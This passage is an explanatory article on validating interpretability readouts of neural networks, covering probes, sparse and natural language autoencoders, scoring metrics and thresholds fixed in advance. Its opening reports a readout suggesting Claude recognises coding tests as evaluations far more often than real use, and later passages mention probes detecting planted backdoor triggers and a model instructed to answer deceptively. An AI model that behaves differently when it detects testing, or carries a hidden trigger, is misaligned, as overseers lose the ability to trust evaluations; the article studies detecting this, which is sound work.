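# Validating Concept Readouts from Neural Networks: Metrics, Baselines and Pass Thresholds Fixed in Advance

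## What a concept readout is and what a pass threshold decides

A concept readout is a procedure that turns the numbers inside a neural network into a statement or score about a concept, such as whether a review is positive, a city lies in Norway, or a prompt is a test. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, build readouts because a network's internal state often contains information that its output leaves out. Many procedures get a respectable evaluation score even on a concept that the network never learned. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the score is good enough to believe, and that decision is most useful when the pass threshold, the minimum score required, is set before anyone sees the data used to judge the readout.

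Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a readout that translates the internal state of the language model Claude into English. The English descriptions indicated that Claude was treating the situation as an evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems that developers use to measure ability, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. If the readout is right, test results are a poorer guide to ordinary use than they appear. In the accompanying technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the readout against. They instead rewrote test inputs to be more realistic and found that the measure fell, as expected. This supports the claim that Claude treats tests as evaluations more often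 than it does real conversations, but it is much weaker evidence for the 26% figure.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector: a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, drawing on the current position and the ones before it, and adds that update to the vector. An activation is the vector the network has computed at one layer for one position in its input. For layer ℓ,

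h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + u_ℓ,

where u_ℓ is the layer's update. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, unroll this sum (leaving out a rescaling step that real networks include). The activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added up to then, so an early activation may still be little more than a record of which word stood at that position.

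A network with 32 layers produces 6,400 activations from a review of 200 tokens. None of them has a component labeled "sentiment", so anyone looking for that concept has to choose which layer and which positions to examine. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, even though the word "bank" alone is not enough to tell whether it applies.

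### Probes, named features and readouts in words

The simplest readout is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The researcher gathers texts, labels each one (positive or negative, say), records the activations, and fits the weights w and the offset b that bring the scores closest to the labels. A simpler variant, mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other and uses the difference as the direction to measure along. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, told true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small open model Llama-3-8B. Because the method needs labels, a probe can find only concepts that somebody was already looking for and had defined well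 enough to label, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "praise in film reviews". That name is a hypothesis, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming as the slowest stage of the work and the stage where the work becomes less reliable.

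One of the two kinds of readout in words is the lens, which lists the words that score highest for an activation. The original, the logit lens of 2020, takes an activation from the middle of the network, applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into next-word scores, and prints the highest-scoring words. Its weakness, Barez and colleagues note, is that middle layers may organise information differently from the last one. Later lenses are meant to correct for this mismatch. The tuned lens learns a conversion for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses the average effect that small changes in the activation have on the final layer.

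The other kind trains a language model to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the describing model receives activations in place of ordinary words, along with a question in plain English, which it answers. The activations might be three vectors recorded at layer 18 while a different model processed a film review. A natural language autoencoder, the method behind the 26% figure, pairs a verbaliser that writes a description of an activation with a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fluent text makes mistakes easy to miss. One description from Anthropic includes the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the input, but they did not appear there. Barez and colleagues report a subtler failure, which they consider severe and widespread. The describing model may work out what the original text was and then answer from the text, as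 any reader could. Its answer can then be correct without revealing anything about how the network processed the text.

To validate a description written in English, a researcher first has to turn it into a score, such as the share of descriptions that mention being tested. After that, validating it is much the same as validating a probe or a named feature.

### How a sentiment probe can earn 82% for the wrong reason

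Suppose a researcher has 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and averages the activations over each review to get a vector of 4,096 numbers. (These figures are invented.) The researcher fits a linear probe on 900 reviews and tests it on the other 100. It gets 82% of them right, where guessing would get 50%.

One possibility is that the probe itself learned to classify sentiment. With 4,096 weights and only 900 reviews, a linear probe can in general fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, which is why it is also tested on the 100 extra reviews. But a probe can pass that test without reading sentiment from the network. If the activations still record which words occur in a review, the probe can learn from the 900 labels that "superb" goes with praise and "tedious" with complaint, and this will work on new reviews too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*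 (2026) warns more generally that a probe with a lot of capacity may learn the task instead of revealing existing structure.

Alternatively, the labels may follow a simpler property than sentiment, such as length. If 82% of the positive reviews in this collection run under 150 words and 82% of the negative ones run over, because annoyed people write more, then a rule that counts words scores 82% without using the network. A readout could plausibly rely on length too, since the length of a text affects the activations, and sentence length was among the properties that early probing studies tried to extract.

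The last possibility is that the researcher tried many probes and reported the one that scored best. With 32 layers and ten settings of the fitting procedure, there are 320 probes to try. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 70%. On 100 test reviews, their measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest will typically be 82% or 83%. The accuracies of real probes on neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but readers can't see it if the report mentions only the best probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotion.

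### Decodable, learned, used

"The network represents sentiment" can mean at least three things, and the 82% bears on them very unequally.

The weakest interpretation is that sentiment can be decoded from the activation. To support it, the readout has to do well on new data and outperform shortcuts such as word count. Even then, the claim is limited, because anyone can already tell the sentiment by reading the review. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's hidden states hold no information that was absent from the complete input. A successful linear probe shows that the activation holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

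A stronger reading is that decoding succeeds because of what the network learned in training. The relevant comparison is the same procedure applied to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from copies with random weights at any layer. Later layers did show an upward trend, so this doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. It does mean that a score well above chance is not enough to show that decoding succeeds because of training.

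The strongest of the three is that the network uses the decoded information to produce its output. To test this, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. A score on labels is not enough, because a network may carry information that its later layers don't use. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), Tigges and colleagues ran such an intervention for sentiment in 2023 and found a single direction that controlled whether the model's output was positive or negative.

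A good probe does not guarantee such a result. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using an SAE, they listed the 100 features most aligned with the probe's direction and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So most of the features that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer, but some did affect it.

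*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a reason not to rank the three claims with use at the top and decodability as a condition for it. In image networks that count objects, probes could easily read the count from certain last-layer activations that no longer affected the prediction. At middle layers, swapping the activations changed the prediction even though probes recovered little of the count from them.

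How much a researcher needs to show depends on what the readout is for. A readout used as an alarm only has to go off at the right times. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes from 2024 that separated, almost without error, inputs that would trigger a planted bad behaviour from inputs that would not. That was enough for detection, but it didn't explain how the behaviour worked. An argument that a model behaves well because it represents a certain concept needs evidence that the model uses that concept.

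### Development set, confirmatory set and the parts of a threshold

It was reasonable for the researcher in the sentiment example to try 320 probes to find out which layer works. The mistake would be to measure the winning probe's performance on the same reviews used to select it. Researchers therefore need two sets of data. They use the development set to make every choice about the readout, its layer and its threshold. They leave the confirmatory set untouched until the rule is fixed, then use it once to decide whether the readout passes. If the probe fails and the researcher changes the layer and tries again on the same reviews, those reviews have helped to choose the readout and now belong to the development set. Exploratory work doesn't need this separation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts from its demands any work that aims to generate hypotheses rather than test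 them.

Tiwari and colleagues checked their result with a similar split. They derived the probe direction and the feature rankings from one half of 1,600 statements and measured the flips on the other half. The order stayed the same, with flip rates of 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Whether the 3.7-point gap between shared and probe-only features counts as confirmation depends on the minimum gap chosen beforehand.

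A pass threshold is the value, fixed in advance, that a specified score must exceed for a specified claim to be accepted. Written in full, it includes the score, the comparison, the number and the claim that a pass allows us to accept. Three separate thresholds for the sentiment probe might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Claim licensed | Score | Comparison | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
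| Sentiment is decodable from layer 20, beyond what length gives away | Probe accuracy on the confirmatory set | Accuracy of a rule that sees only the word count | More than 10 points higher |
| Decoding succeeds because of what the network learned | Probe accuracy on the confirmatory set | Accuracy of probes fitted in the same way to 100 untrained copies of the network | More than 5 points above the best copy |
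| The network uses the decoded sentiment | Share of outputs that change from positive to negative when the researcher removes the probe's direction | The same share for a random direction | More than 15 points higher |

The first two rows use the same score. A probe at 82% could pass one and fail the other, and a reader told only "accuracy above 80%" could not tell which it had passed. Readers can also attach whatever claim they like to a bare number. *The Dead Salmons* lists this among its failure modes and gives the example of reporting that a concept is linearly decodable as though that showed the network computes it.

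A well-stated claim should also say where the score should stay low. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), a study of 25 networks, states that if a network encodes grammaticality as such, a probe fitted on some grammatical phenomena should carry over to others but not to properties that merely tend to accompany grammaticality. A probe that responds to everything fails this test, even if it is accurate on the original task.

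The threshold's value is the hardest part to defend. Barez and colleagues, who propose their own evaluation framework, admit that the accuracy required for success may lack theoretical grounding and must be calibrated by experiment. Fixing a threshold of 10 points in advance doesn't make 10 the right value, but it does prevent a researcher from lowering the threshold to 7 after seeing a result of 8.

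If the sentiment probe falls short of its threshold, the claim in that row of the table remains unproven, but this doesn't show that the claim is false. The network may represent sentiment in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages.

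## Scoring a readout against labels: variance explained, accuracy and their limits

The sentiment probe's 82% is a share of right answers, a kind of score that suits a concept with two values. Many concepts come in degrees instead. If a researcher wants to decode the rating a critic gave, or the year of an event, a readout that misses the year by one should score better than a readout that misses it by fifty. The usual score for such concepts is R², the share of variance in the labels that the readout predicts:

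R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean).

Suppose a probe predicts ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 8 for four invented reviews whose actual ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The squared errors add up to 2. The mean rating is 5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Perfect predictions would give 1, and predicting 5 for every review would give 0. R² has no lower limit. If the probe had the order backwards and predicted 8, 6, 4 and 2, the squared errors would add up to 80 and R² would be −3.

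R² can be negative on held-out data, where reading it as a share of variance makes little sense. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, instead define it as a comparison between the model under test and a null model that ignores the input and always predicts the average label. A positive R² is the fraction of the null model's squared error that the readout removes, and a negative R² means that the readout has a larger squared error than the null model.

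The null model's average has to come from the training data. A researcher who uses the average of the held-out labels has given the null model a look at the answers. That hardly matters when both sets are large and similar, but it matters a lot if the training reviews come from a generous website and the held-out reviews from a harsh one. (A similar ratio, the fraction of variance explained or FVE, measures how much of the activation itself a reconstruction recovers. It involves no concept labels.)

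### R² and squared correlation

*Development of artificial neural network models to predict the PAMPA effective permeability*, a paper on drug absorption, points out that several different statistics are called "R-squared". People most often confuse R² with the squared correlation between predictions and labels. Suppose the labels are 1, 2 and 3 and the readout predicts 3, 4 and 5. Each prediction is exactly 2 more than its label, so the squared correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 12, while the labels' squared deviations from their mean add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5. Squaring also hides the sign of the correlation, so the probe that had the four ratings backwards has a squared correlation of 1 too.

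Variance explained and squared correlation are easy to confuse because they are equal for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored on its own training data. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) attributes this to the fitting procedure, which makes the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. On new data, the errors can be correlated with the predictions, and the expected squared correlation is generally higher than the expected variance explained. The gap depends on calibration, meaning whether a prediction that is one unit higher goes with a label that is one unit higher on average. Overfitted probes tend to be poorly calibrated because their predictions vary too widely.

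The choice between correlation and R² depends on what the readout is for. If it only has to rank texts from least to most positive, correlation is enough, left unsquared so that a backwards readout gets a negative score. If someone will act on the predicted value itself, R² is the right score.

### What fitting noise does to the score

Least squares chooses the weights that make the squared errors on the training examples as small as possible, and it will find a pattern even where none exists. If the labels are pure noise, the expected R² on the training data is

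p / (n − 1),

where p is the number of predictors and n the number of examples. One way to see this is to picture the n labels as a single arrow in a space with one dimension per example. Subtracting the mean takes away one dimension and leaves n − 1. The fitted probe can reproduce whatever part of the arrow lies in the p dimensions that the predictors span, and an arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, p/(n − 1) of its squared length there. With 100 predictors and 501 examples, that comes to 0.20 for labels that mean nothing. With as many predictors as examples, R² is 1.

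Scoring on held-out data removes the inflation and usually overshoots, because the weights that the probe fitted to noise add error when it meets new examples. Tipton derives the size of this effect for the case where a researcher leaves out one example at a time, fits the model on the rest and predicts the one left out. For least squares,

expected held-out R² ≈ (nψ − 1) / (n − 1), where ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1) / ((n − p − 1)D*).

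Here ρ² is the true share, the part of label variance that the best possible weights would explain in the whole population. D* lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when all examples have equal influence on the fit. Putting 100 predictors, 501 examples and a D* of 1 into the formula gives the last column of this table.

| True share ρ² | Expected R² on the training data | Expected R² on held-out data |
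|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

A held-out score of zero does not show that a concept is absent. In the table's second row, the activations carry a fifth of the label variance in linear form, yet the probe does no better than guessing the mean. Uneven influence makes this problem worse. In one of Tipton's examples, with skewed and overlapping predictors, D* fell to 0.55. At that value, the true share in the table would have to be about 0.32 for the probe to match guessing the mean. With nearly as many predictors as examples, Tipton's simulations produced held-out R² values as low as −29.

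A readout can fail in this way and still correlate with the labels. At the break-even point in the table, where the expected R² is zero, Tipton's formulas give an expected correlation of about 0.32 between predictions and labels, which many papers would report as a modest success.

An older remedy, adjusted R², corrects the training score for the number of predictors. But it estimates the true share of variance explained in the population, not how well the fitted probe will predict new data.

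Negative scores also occur when researchers deliberately train probes on meaningless labels. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assigned random target values to short token sequences and tested the probes on held-out sequences. R² was below zero throughout, so selectivity, the real score minus this control score, was higher than the real score.

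The standard defence against overfitting is a ridge penalty. The researcher adds κ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that the fit minimises, which pulls all the weights towards zero. The pull is strongest along directions in which the predictors barely vary. In Tipton's version of the formula for ridge, an effective number of predictors takes the place of p:

p_eff = Σ λ_j / (λ_j + κ),

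where λ_j measures how much the examples vary along the j-th direction. A direction with λ far above κ counts as nearly one full predictor, and one with λ far below κ counts as almost none. On pure noise, a heavy penalty brings the held-out R² up from −0.26 to roughly zero, because the probe ends up predicting something close to the mean. It also lowers the training score, though not reliably enough for anyone to trust a training score under ridge.

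Ridge can fit a probe with more weights than examples, as in the sentiment example with its 4,096 weights and 900 reviews, but it can't make up for a shortage of labels. If the 4,096 entries were uncorrelated, contributed about equally, and jointly explained half the variance in the ratings, Tipton's formula would give an expected held-out R² of only about 0.05, even with the best penalty. The entries of a real activation are correlated, which lowers the effective number of predictors. A real probe's R² will therefore often fall less far below 0.5, at least if the concept lies along directions in which the activations vary a lot.

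A low held-out score may reflect a weak relationship or too small a study. Tipton illustrates this with a published study that tried to predict personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 people and reported correlations of 0.20 to 0.40. Tipton's formulas, which use only the study's design, indicate that least squares could not have been expected to predict better than the mean, while ridge regression could. A researcher can do the same calculation for a probe before collecting any labels, to avoid setting a threshold that the planned sample could never reach.

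### The same error over a different spread

R² is one minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the variance of the labels, so it depends on the dataset as well as on the readout's error. The same mean squared error of 4 gives an R² of 0.6 when the labels have a variance of 10 and 0.2 when they have a variance of 5.

Dividing by the label variance is still useful because it removes the unit of measurement. Hawinkel and colleagues note that the mean squared error depends on that unit and on how variable the data are, so an error of 4 could be large or small. But dividing doesn't make scores comparable between datasets with different spreads, and researchers can easily raise R² without improving the readout. If they drop all the lukewarm reviews and keep equal numbers rated 1 and 10, the variance becomes 20.25, and the same error of 4 gives an R² of 0.80. Reporting the mean squared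 error and the label variance next to R² lets readers catch this.

The spread of the labels also affects R² within a single dataset. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, called folds, and holds out each in turn. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining the results. One pools the squared errors from all folds before computing a single R², and the other computes an R² for each fold and averages them. Suppose two folds have equal size and equal mean, label variances of 10 and 5, and a mean squared error of 4 each. The average of the two scores is 0.40, while the pooled score is 1 − 4/7.5, or about 0.47. With a threshold of 0.45, the readout would pass if the errors were pooled and fail if the scores were averaged.

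If a label combines a simple property with the one of interest, R² can also be high because of the simple property alone. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to predict the log probability of each token given the two tokens before it. This target is the sum of three parts: how common the token is in general, what the previous token adds, and what the token before that adds. The best layer reached a held-out R² of 0.764 on the full target. When the probe had to predict only the third part, which is the only one that tests whether the activations record statistics about three-token sequences, the best R² was 0.179. Most of the 0.764 came from the easier parts, since general frequency alone could be decoded with an R² of 0.886.

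### The most that noisy labels allow

Labels for concepts such as sentiment usually come from people, who disagree with each other and with their own earlier labels. Suppose 80% of the variance in a set of labels is true signal and the other 20% is independent noise. A readout that recovered the signal perfectly would still miss the noise, so its expected R² would be 0.80, the label ceiling. A readout may exceed this ceiling by chance on a small held-out set. An R² of 0.52 is 65% of the ceiling.

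To estimate the ceiling, a researcher needs repeated ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a method that works even if some items have more ratings than others, or provoke more disagreement. For each item, take the variance of its ratings and divide by the number of ratings, which gives the noise in that item's average. Then average this noise over all items and compare it with the variance of the item averages:

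label ceiling = 1 − (mean noise variance of an item's average) / (variance of the item averages).

Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. In an invented example, four people rate each review, and their ratings of the same review have a variance of 0.8. The average of the four ratings then has a noise variance of 0.2. If these averages have a variance of 1.0 across reviews, the ceiling on variance explained is 0.80.

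With sixteen raters per review instead of four, the noise variance falls to 0.05 and the total variance to 0.85, which raises the ceiling to 0.94. The same readout would then have an expected R² of 0.61 instead of 0.52, but its share of the ceiling would still be 65%. The share is therefore better than R² for comparisons across datasets whose labels differ in quality.

The ceilings of real datasets vary widely. Cumlin split the raters of four public datasets in half and estimated each ceiling from one half alone. The estimates were 0.80 for a collection of speech recordings rated for quality, 0.73 for film ratings, 0.50 for the emotional intensity of songs and 0.26 for another speech collection. According to the method, these figures should match the correlations between the two halves' average ratings, which were close at 0.80, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.30. An R² of 0.25 would be near the ceiling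 for the second speech collection but far below it for the first.

The ceiling on a correlation is the square root of the ceiling on R². An R² ceiling of 0.80, for example, gives a correlation ceiling of about 0.89, and mixing up the two scales gives wrong percentages. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models predict the feelings that images evoke in viewers, reports its best model's correlations as a share of a human ceiling. The model reached 98% or more for how pleasant an image feels, but only 56–68% for arousal (how stirring it is). The paper's ceiling is the correlation between two halves of the raters, which was 0.69 for arousal in one dataset. The highest attainable correlation, by Cumlin's derivation, is the square root of that, 0.83, or more if the model is scored against the average of all the raters. The true shares for arousal are therefore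 lower than reported, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that label noise can't explain the gap.

The calculation depends on the raters' errors being independent. If they all mistake long reviews for negative ones, the formula counts their shared mistake as signal, and a readout that detects length can approach the ceiling. Labels from a language model add to this risk, because the same model may repeat its mistake on every run. A high ceiling then shows that the labels are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

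### Yes-or-no concepts: accuracy and AUROC

For a concept with two values, the equivalent of guessing the mean is to give the more common answer every time. The accuracy of this baseline is the majority rate, and a readout's accuracy means little unless compared with it. If 3% of prompts are tests, a readout that labels every prompt "not a test" is 97% accurate.

Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activation just before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe was about 93% accurate. Always guessing the more common form would have been right 66.9% of the time, so the probe eliminated nearly four fifths of the errors that guess would have made. A rule that used only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, and the probe eliminated just over half of that rule's errors.

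Accuracy also depends on the chosen cut-off, the score a probe's output must reach to count as a yes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three positive reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The positive review has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

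AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score is doubled or shifted. It also doesn't depend on how common the concept is. These properties make it convenient for comparing probes across datasets, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to build an alarm. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of tests while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. Among 10,000 prompts of which 100 are tests, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong despite the high AUROC. For a rare concept, researchers should also report the number of false alarms at the intended cut-off.

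### The share of label entropy removed

Neither accuracy nor AUROC depends on whether the probe's stated probabilities are any good. Cross-entropy does. It is the average of −ln q over the held-out examples, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The comparison is with the entropy of the labels,

H(Y) = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of examples with label k. This is the cross-entropy of someone who knows the base rates and nothing else. The share of label entropy that the probe removes is

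1 − cross-entropy / H(Y).

For balanced yes-or-no labels, the entropy H(Y) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.40 nats removes a fraction 1 − 0.40/0.693 of that entropy, or about 0.42. Like R², this fraction is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that guesses the base rates, and negative for one that does worse.

A negative score usually comes from overconfidence. Suppose two probes give the same answers on balanced labels and are right 80% of the time. The first always assigns its answer a probability of 80%. Its cross-entropy is 0.50, so it removes 28% of the entropy and scores 0.28. The second always assigns 99%, which raises its cross-entropy to 0.93 and lowers its score to −0.34.

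Something similar happened with real probes in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studied five versions of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, each trained somewhat differently to produce internal "visual" vectors before answering. Zhang, Fang and Liang trained linear probes to predict the correct answer (A, B, C or D) from the activation that the model uses to produce its answer. The test had 191 questions, with A correct for 71, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. The entropy of these labels is 1.267 nats and the majority rate is 37.2%.

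| Model version | Probe accuracy | Held-out cross-entropy (nats) | Share of label entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR (the baseline) | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.09 |
| N-LVR | 66.0% | 1.307 | −0.03 |
| D-LVR | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.11 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% | 1.954 | −0.54 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% | 1.935 | −0.53 |

Three of the five probes had a worse cross-entropy than guessing the base rates, yet all three were between 11 and 29 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The ranking also depends on the score used, since N-LVR is slightly ahead of D-LVR on accuracy but well behind it on cross-entropy.

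Zhang and colleagues interpret the N-LVR result as a probe that is usually right but with low confidence. That is possible, since spreading the probability evenly over four letters gives a cross-entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is already more than the label entropy. Low confidence can't fully explain the results for the two P-LVR probes, because their cross-entropies are far above 1.386 nats. They must have made some mistakes with high confidence, which is unsurprising for probes with 2,048 inputs and only about 150 training questions.

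As the paper notes, the entropy that a probe removes is a lower bound on the information in the activation, so a negative value can't show that the information is missing. Here the accuracies suggest that it was present. The probes' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and a researcher could probably fix much of that by rescaling them on development data. The score also depends on the baseline entropy. If the paper had used 1.386 nats, which assumes that all four letters are equally common, N-LVR's score would have been positive.

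### Description length, or charging for the probe's complexity

A probe that has learned a simple rule may reach the same held-out score as one that has memorised a long list of words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that distinguishes the two. The underlying principle dates from 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it as the idea that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of it.

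A probe can be scored by the total number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the same activations, where fewer is better. Without using the activations, sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits. If the activations make the labels predictable, the sender can use a probe to shorten the message, but the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses the method, describes two ways to calculate this length. The variational way adds a term for complexity to the number of bits needed to send the labels. This term measures how far the fitted distribution over the probe's weights is from a distribution chosen in advance. In the online way, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and before each block sender and receiver fit the same probe to everything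 sent so far. Each label then takes −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the current probe gave it. This way has no separate term for complexity, but a complicated rule takes more examples to learn, so the early blocks take more bits.

Here are two invented sets of activations for the same 1,000 labels.

| Labels sent | Cost per label, activations A | Cost per label, activations B |
|---|---|---|
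| 1–100 | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| 101–200 | 0.6 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 201–400 | 0.5 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Total | 560 bits | 630 bits |

By the end, both probes predict equally well, so an ordinary held-out score would show no difference. The description length is 70 bits shorter for A because the probe needed fewer examples to find the pattern there.

*EigenNoise* (2022) chose description length over accuracy because random representations sometimes scored about as well as trained ones on accuracy, and because description length changed less with the probe's random starting point and settings. However, description length grows with the number of labels, so scores can only be compared on the same data. It also depends on the kind of probe and on the block sizes (or, in the variational version, on the distribution chosen in advance), so researchers have to fix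 these before comparing anything. And a shortcut such as word count may be very easy to learn, which would also produce a short description length.

### Matching the score to the concept

| Type of concept | Suitable score | What the score ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity whose value matters, such as a year | Held-out R², with the mean squared error and label variance | Which part of a mixed label the readout predicts |
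| A quantity where only the order matters | Held-out correlation | Predictions that are all too high or on the wrong scale |
| A quantity rated by people who disagree | Held-out R² as a share of the label ceiling | Mistakes that the raters have in common |
| A yes-or-no concept, with both answers common | Accuracy next to the majority rate | How confident the readout is, and which kind of mistake it makes |
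| A rare yes-or-no concept | AUROC, with the false alarms at the intended cut-off | For AUROC alone, the base rate and the cut-off |
| A concept with two or more categories, where someone will use the probabilities | Share of label entropy removed | Information that a badly calibrated probe fails to use |
| Any labelled concept, when comparing layers or networks on the same labels | Description length | Whether the easily learned pattern is the intended concept |

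## Scoring a readout by how well it rebuilds the activation

All the scores so far compare a readout with concept labels. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders learn without labels, and their developers usually score them by rebuilding the original activation from the features or the description and measuring how close the copy comes. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

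FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries, and E is the average over many activations. As with R², the score is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation and 1 if it is always a perfect copy.

But the target is now the activation, and either score can be high while the other is low. In an invented example, the variances of all the activation's entries add up to 200, and sentiment accounts for 1 of that, along a direction unrelated to everything else. A reconstruction that keeps everything except sentiment has an FVE of 0.995, yet no probe could recover sentiment from it. Keeping only sentiment lowers the FVE to 0.005, but a probe could then recover sentiment perfectly.

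### One reconstruction, several values of FVE

Researchers use the name "explained variance" for more than one formula. The formula above divides the total squared error by the total squared deviation from the mean and subtracts the result from 1. For two activations with squared errors of 1 and 1 and squared deviations of 10 and 2, it gives 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. Another version averages the ratios for each activation before subtracting, which gives 1 − (1/10 + 1/2)/2, or 0.70. A readout can therefore pass under one formula and fail under the other, as can happen with pooling or averaging R² over folds.

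The ratio of totals is better because it is a true share of the variance. The average of ratios gives extra weight to activations near the mean, and it divides by zero if one lies exactly on the mean. A comparison between two SAEs may well come out the same under both formulas, but a threshold fixed for one doesn't apply to the other.

Another version computes the score separately for each entry of the activation and averages the results. If two entries have variances of 100 and 1, and the mean squared error is 1 for both, the score computed from totals is 0.98 and the average over entries is about 0.50. Rotating the coordinate system also changes the average over entries, even though the reconstruction is no better or worse.

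A few very long activations can also make the FVE misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such rare, long activations in the open model Gemma-3-27B. If 99 of 100 activations have a squared deviation of 1 and the other has a squared deviation of 9,901, a method that copies the long one and returns the mean for the rest has an FVE of 0.99. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling every activation to length 1 before computing errors. Their FVE therefore doesn't measure whether the descriptions preserve an activation's length.

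Some researchers report the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 when both point the same way. This score can be high even if the reconstruction is the same for every activation. If activations have length 1 and their average has a squared length of 0.6 (another invented figure), then always returning the average gives a mean cosine similarity of 0.77 but an FVE of 0.

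FVE also depends on the text used to measure it. About 95% of the training data for the Claude autoencoders resembled the web text and documents used in pretraining, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. An FVE measured on similar text may not hold for long coding sessions, where an auditor might want to use the tool. A threshold such as "FVE above 0.7" is therefore incomplete without the formula, normalisation, layer and data.

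### What improves as a language autoencoder's FVE rises

The verbaliser and the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

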